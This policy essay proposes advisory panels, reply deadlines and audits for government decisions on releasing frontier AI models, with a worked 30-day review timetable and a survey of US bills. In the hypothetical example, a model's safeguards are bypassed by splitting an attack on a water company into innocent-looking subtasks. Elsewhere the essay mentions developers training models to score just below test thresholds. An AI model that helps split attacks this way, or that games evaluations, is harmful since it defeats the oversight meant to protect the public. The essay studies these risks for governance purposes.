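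Control over appointments matters as much as access. Kennedy could replace all 17 members of the vaccine committee because he alone had the power to appoint them. If the commerce secretary, congressional leaders and the National Academies of Sciences each chose a third of an AI panel, none of the three could replace the whole panel. Appointments might take longer, as the long vacancy in the chair of the UK's Climate Change Committee suggests, and members might act as delegates of whoever picked them. The case for shared appointment is plausible but weakly supported, because it rests mainly on comparing a few bodies that differ in many other ways.

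Open calls favour organisations with staff to answer them. A government can pay campaign groups and independent academics for the time it takes to read a technical file, much as citizens' assemblies pay their members. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, at $15 million a year. Ten grants of $150,000 would cost a tenth of that. Officials would have to choose the recipients, and a group that relied on the money might hesitate to criticise them. Payment probably widens participation, but researchers know little about whether it changes decisions.

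The law can also set a deadline for the official's reply, as it does for transport safety in the United States. Replies about a new AI model would have to come within days. They would take staff time and some would lack substance, but they would give legislators and opponents a record to use later. There is good evidence that officials reply when the law requires it, but much weaker evidence that having to reply changes what they do.

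A deadline with no penalty favors whoever benefits when it is missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework in which a government evaluator must test a model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline. A law could instead extend the review by two weeks if the official failed to reply on time. It should allow only one extension, because an official who wanted a delay could get one by not replying.

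Legislators could go further and give the panel's advice temporary legal force. Advice that takes effect automatically has the strongest record of changing what happens, as when a vaccine recommendation triggers insurance coverage, but it also gives people more reason to try to control the panel. In the United States, legal force would also limit who could choose the members, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't appoint people who exercise significant authority under federal law. A panel that congressional leaders helped choose could therefore give advice, but that advice probably couldn't be legally binding.

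Last, someone outside the department should check what happened to the advice. Nobody had that job when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Such a check costs little, but the people who do it need to see the confidential papers and be free to publish unwelcome findings. Decades of scoring G7 promises show that such checks are feasible, but they don't show that scoring makes governments keep more promises.

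### One model, 30 days

To see how these choices fit together, suppose Congress has made the commerce secretary responsible for decisions on new models, with the power to limit a release. A developer has built a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer plans to give it to selected banks and power companies on day 31 and to the public a month later.

For each model, the government picks nine advisers by lot from a standing pool of 18. Three separate authorities appointed the advisers, and security staff vetted them. Neither an open call nor a citizens' assembly could be run within the 30 days, so both advised months earlier on how much added risk the country should accept in return for a model's benefits.

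The secretary asks the nine to choose between three options: (A) let both releases go ahead, (B) allow the release to banks and power companies but hold back the public one until the developer fixes specified faults, or (C) hold back both.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer gives government testers access to the model and hands over its own safety report |
| 2 | The secretary sends the panel the question and the options; members declare their interests, and reserves replace anyone with a conflict |
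| 3–14 | Testers examine the model; until day 7, members can ask for up to three additional tests |
| 15–16 | Testers write a briefing paper and the developer adds a short reply; the secretary's staff then seal a note of their provisional view |
| 17–19 | Members read the papers in a secure room and take no copies away |
| 20 | In a closed session, members question the testers, the developer and an outside critic with security clearance |
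| 21 | Members vote on the record and write down their reasons |
| 22–23 | Officials cut dangerous details, members check that the cuts don't distort the advice, and the panel publishes the question, the vote and a summary |
| 24–28 | The secretary decides and publishes a written reply |
| 29–30 | The developer adjusts its plans |
| 120 | The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, publishes the sealed note and reports on what the secretary and the developer did |

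Suppose the testers find that the model refuses a direct request to attack a water company, but carries out the attack when a user splits it into small, innocent-looking tasks. Six members vote for B, two for A and one for C, and the majority suggests 60 days for repairs. The published summary reports that users can get round the safeguards with modest effort but leaves out the method. The secretary accepts B but delays the public release by only 30 days, arguing that small firms need the model to find flaws in their own software.

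On day 120 the GAO reveals that staff had favoured A. Outsiders could then compare the panel's advice and the decision with a record of what the government thought beforehand, which FDA voting data don't include. Staff wrote the note after the tests but before the vote, so it helps separate the panel's effect from that of the test results. The note would miss any influence members had through the tests they requested, and events between day 16 and day 28 could also have changed the secretary's mind.

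### Where the panel could fail

The timetable leaves 12 days for testing. The June order provides for government access for "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer only 20. The other steps would still take 18 days, leaving two for testing. Shortening the reading and the hearing would give the testers more time but leave members less time to find anything the testers had missed.

Testers may also be too busy. If two developers hand over models in the same week, a small team must split its time between them or test one after the other. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the requirement in the framework it examined is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with every release.

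A developer may change the model after the tests, for instance by rewriting its safeguards on day 25. The panel's advice would then concern a version that won't be released. The law could require developers to declare late changes and let the secretary repeat the affected tests, but some updates would still be missed, and a strict rule would discourage last-minute safety fixes.

The review starts late in a model's life. By day 1, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and a panel that advises only on release has no say over that period. The campaign groups that wrote to the Senate complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Some releases are also irreversible. If the developer publishes the weights, people can copy and alter the model, and the check on day 120 can only record the damage.

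The secretary may not be the one who decides. Interested groups could go straight to the White House between the vote and the reply, as they did on peptides. The sealed note and the published summary would make a sudden change easier to notice, but they would not show who had asked for it.

### The openings at the end of 2026

| Process | Who decides what | Public comment or outside advice | Duty to reply |
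|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release access framework | The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count; developers take part voluntarily | None in the order | None in the order |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A commerce under secretary licenses verifiers; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Comments on regulations; expert panels on verifiers' licences | To significant comments on regulations |
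| MONITOR Act | A new regulator approves advanced models before release | Probably comments on regulations, under general law | Probably the same |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Informal comments on the draft; probably comments on later regulations | Probably the same |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office oversees large developers | Comments on any regulations | A published assessment of the comments |
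| UN call for a global framework | Nothing yet | A scientific panel and an annual dialogue | None |

The American access framework offers outsiders the least influence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order behind it, directed several departments to design the framework with AI developers within 60 days. The NSA director decides which models it covers after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which developers help to choose. Nobody outside government and the industry has a role, and the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

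The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, outsiders still could not establish which models it covers, who may see it, or whether developers may share models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify withholding the name of the person who decides, the deadlines, or the way to contest a decision.

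The framework has weaknesses besides secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency and left out other developers.

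The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders more leverage. Under the July version, officials would write regulations through the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure, but they would have only 180 days from the law's passage to finish three sets of rules. A 60-day comment period would leave them four months to write the proposals, read the responses and draft the final text, while also setting up a new office.

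The bill also provides for expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks. They would advise the under secretary on whether to license a verification organisation or revoke its licence, but not on whether a particular model should go ahead. The under secretary would write the rules for forming the panels, so the bill doesn't settle who appoints their members. Members of the public could report serious incidents in confidence. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public.

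The bill gives a panel no role in its strongest power, the commerce secretary's authority to suspend a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could do so by making a written finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The summary describes no equivalent process for a verifier or a member of the public who believes that the secretary should have acted and didn't. Congress would receive every order, along with reports twice a year.

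Congress could add a panel to this scheme without slowing an emergency response. The secretary could issue a provisional order immediately, and the panel could advise on a final order in the 45 days before the provisional one expired. The timetable in the example above takes 28 days from access to reply, which fits within that period.

The bill gives some evidence that consultation on a draft can work. Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier version, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June to get feedback from experts and the public before introducing the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The campaign group Public Knowledge objected that the draft would override too many state laws. By July the sponsors had limited the override to catastrophic risk, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy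 and consumer protection, and Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the improvements in a release held in the archive Capitol Releases.

The bill has a published draft, a recorded objection and a matching change, which is more than most AI strategies offer. However, the account comes mainly from the sponsors and from groups whose praise they chose to quote, and a narrower override may also have been easier to pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the latest version no longer overrides stronger state laws at all. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, is not formally on the latest one, and his departure could explain that change as well as any comment could.

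The same article describes two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. It would meet the first condition on the list better than anything now in force, because a regulator would have to decide on every such model. Congress could then attach a panel to that decision, as with medicines.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, in effect banning fully automated AI research. The public has as much claim as engineers to be heard on how fast the technology should move. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. But the delay would leave time to consult properly on the standards, and the commerce secretary could still issue emergency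 halting orders almost at once. Because the bill is still a discussion draft, outsiders can ask now for an advisory panel or a duty to reply.

When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the public will have no say in whether a framework is good enough. The state's general rulemaking law is more useful because it requires an agency that proposes a regulation to take comments and then publish an assessment of them, with its reasons for rejecting any significant alternative. If the state office that oversees developers writes detailed rules under the Act, New Yorkers could get fuller answers than Canada or the White House gave people who commented on their AI plans. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding duties like those in the RAISE Act on catastrophic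 risk.

In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. No draft exists yet. The UN does have a 40-member scientific panel, which the General Assembly appointed from the Secretary-General's list, and an annual dialogue on AI governance for governments, companies and campaigners. Splitting nomination from appointment makes the panel harder for one person to control, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can require a government to respond. As with the AI summits, outsiders have the best chance of influencing the framework before negotiators agree on a first text.

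### Delay, capture and leaks

Developers would object to any consultation that held up a release. Before Trump signed the June order, industry representatives argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The panel in the example fits inside a period of access that the government already requests, so it adds no delay if the tests would have taken that long anyway. If officials would otherwise have cleared the model in ten days, the panel delays the release by 18 days. When rivals release models within weeks of each other, a developer can lose customers in that time, and companies that want to use the model to repair their own software also have to wait 18 days longer.

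Most models should therefore go without a panel. The law could require one only for models that score above a set level in government tests. Whoever set that level could make it high enough to avoid consulting panels, and the FDA now brings few new drugs to its advisers. Letting a third of the pool of panel members call in a model that officials had exempted could reduce this risk.

A panel could also become too close to the industry, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work or have worked for a developer. A ban on all financial ties would exclude much of the expertise. A narrower rule could let people with a stake in the developer or a direct rival give evidence but not vote. The July version of FRONTIER is stricter with verifiers, which would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the GAO would report every year on whether they remained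 independent. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which would have a reason to be lenient if it wanted to be hired again.

Developers also influence policy without panels. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER. Companies will make such proposals however a consultation is designed, but a panel that votes and gives reasons in public at least offers legislators a second opinion on them.

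Disclosing too much and hiding too much both create risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that malicious actors may target the sensitive model details that the government collects. Nine members reading in a secure room would add a little to that risk, but they need test results, not the model's weights. Officials may more often hide too much. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that cuts part of a published safety report would have to describe and justify the cut, keep the removed text for five years and send the full version to the under secretary. The same rule could apply to officials who edit a panel's summary.

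### Expertise and elected legislatures

Most people can't judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A single review mixes that technical question with a choice about values, but a government can separate them. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer has done enough to reduce a risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains. Experts can estimate how likely an attack is, but they have no special authority on how many lives a country should put at risk for faster drug discovery, or on whether the same people would enjoy the benefits and bear the harm. The bill would have verifiers hired by the developers apply this test.

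A citizens' assembly could advise on that choice before any particular model arrived. The British jurors who considered explanations of AI decisions were not engineers, but they gave the regulator usable views on when accuracy mattered more than an explanation. Their task was easier because the evidence was public and nobody had a product waiting for release. Members of an assembly on frontier AI would have to rely on experts to describe dangers they could not examine themselves, so organisers would need to invite experts who disagree.

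Others argue that elected legislators should decide these questions, and that consultation, like the voluntary promises in the White House Accord, gives officials and companies a substitute for law. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want Congress to let the government set binding standards, with mandatory independent evaluation. They are right that a panel can't replace such rules. Unless an official has the power to delay a model, the developer can ignore even a panel's unanimous advice to delay it.

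Legislators can't vote on every model within 30 days, so even under the strictest of the bills they would have to leave individual decisions to an official. But they can decide how much power that official has, who appoints the advisers, and what happens if the official ignores them. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early December 2026, so their sponsors could still add provisions on these points.
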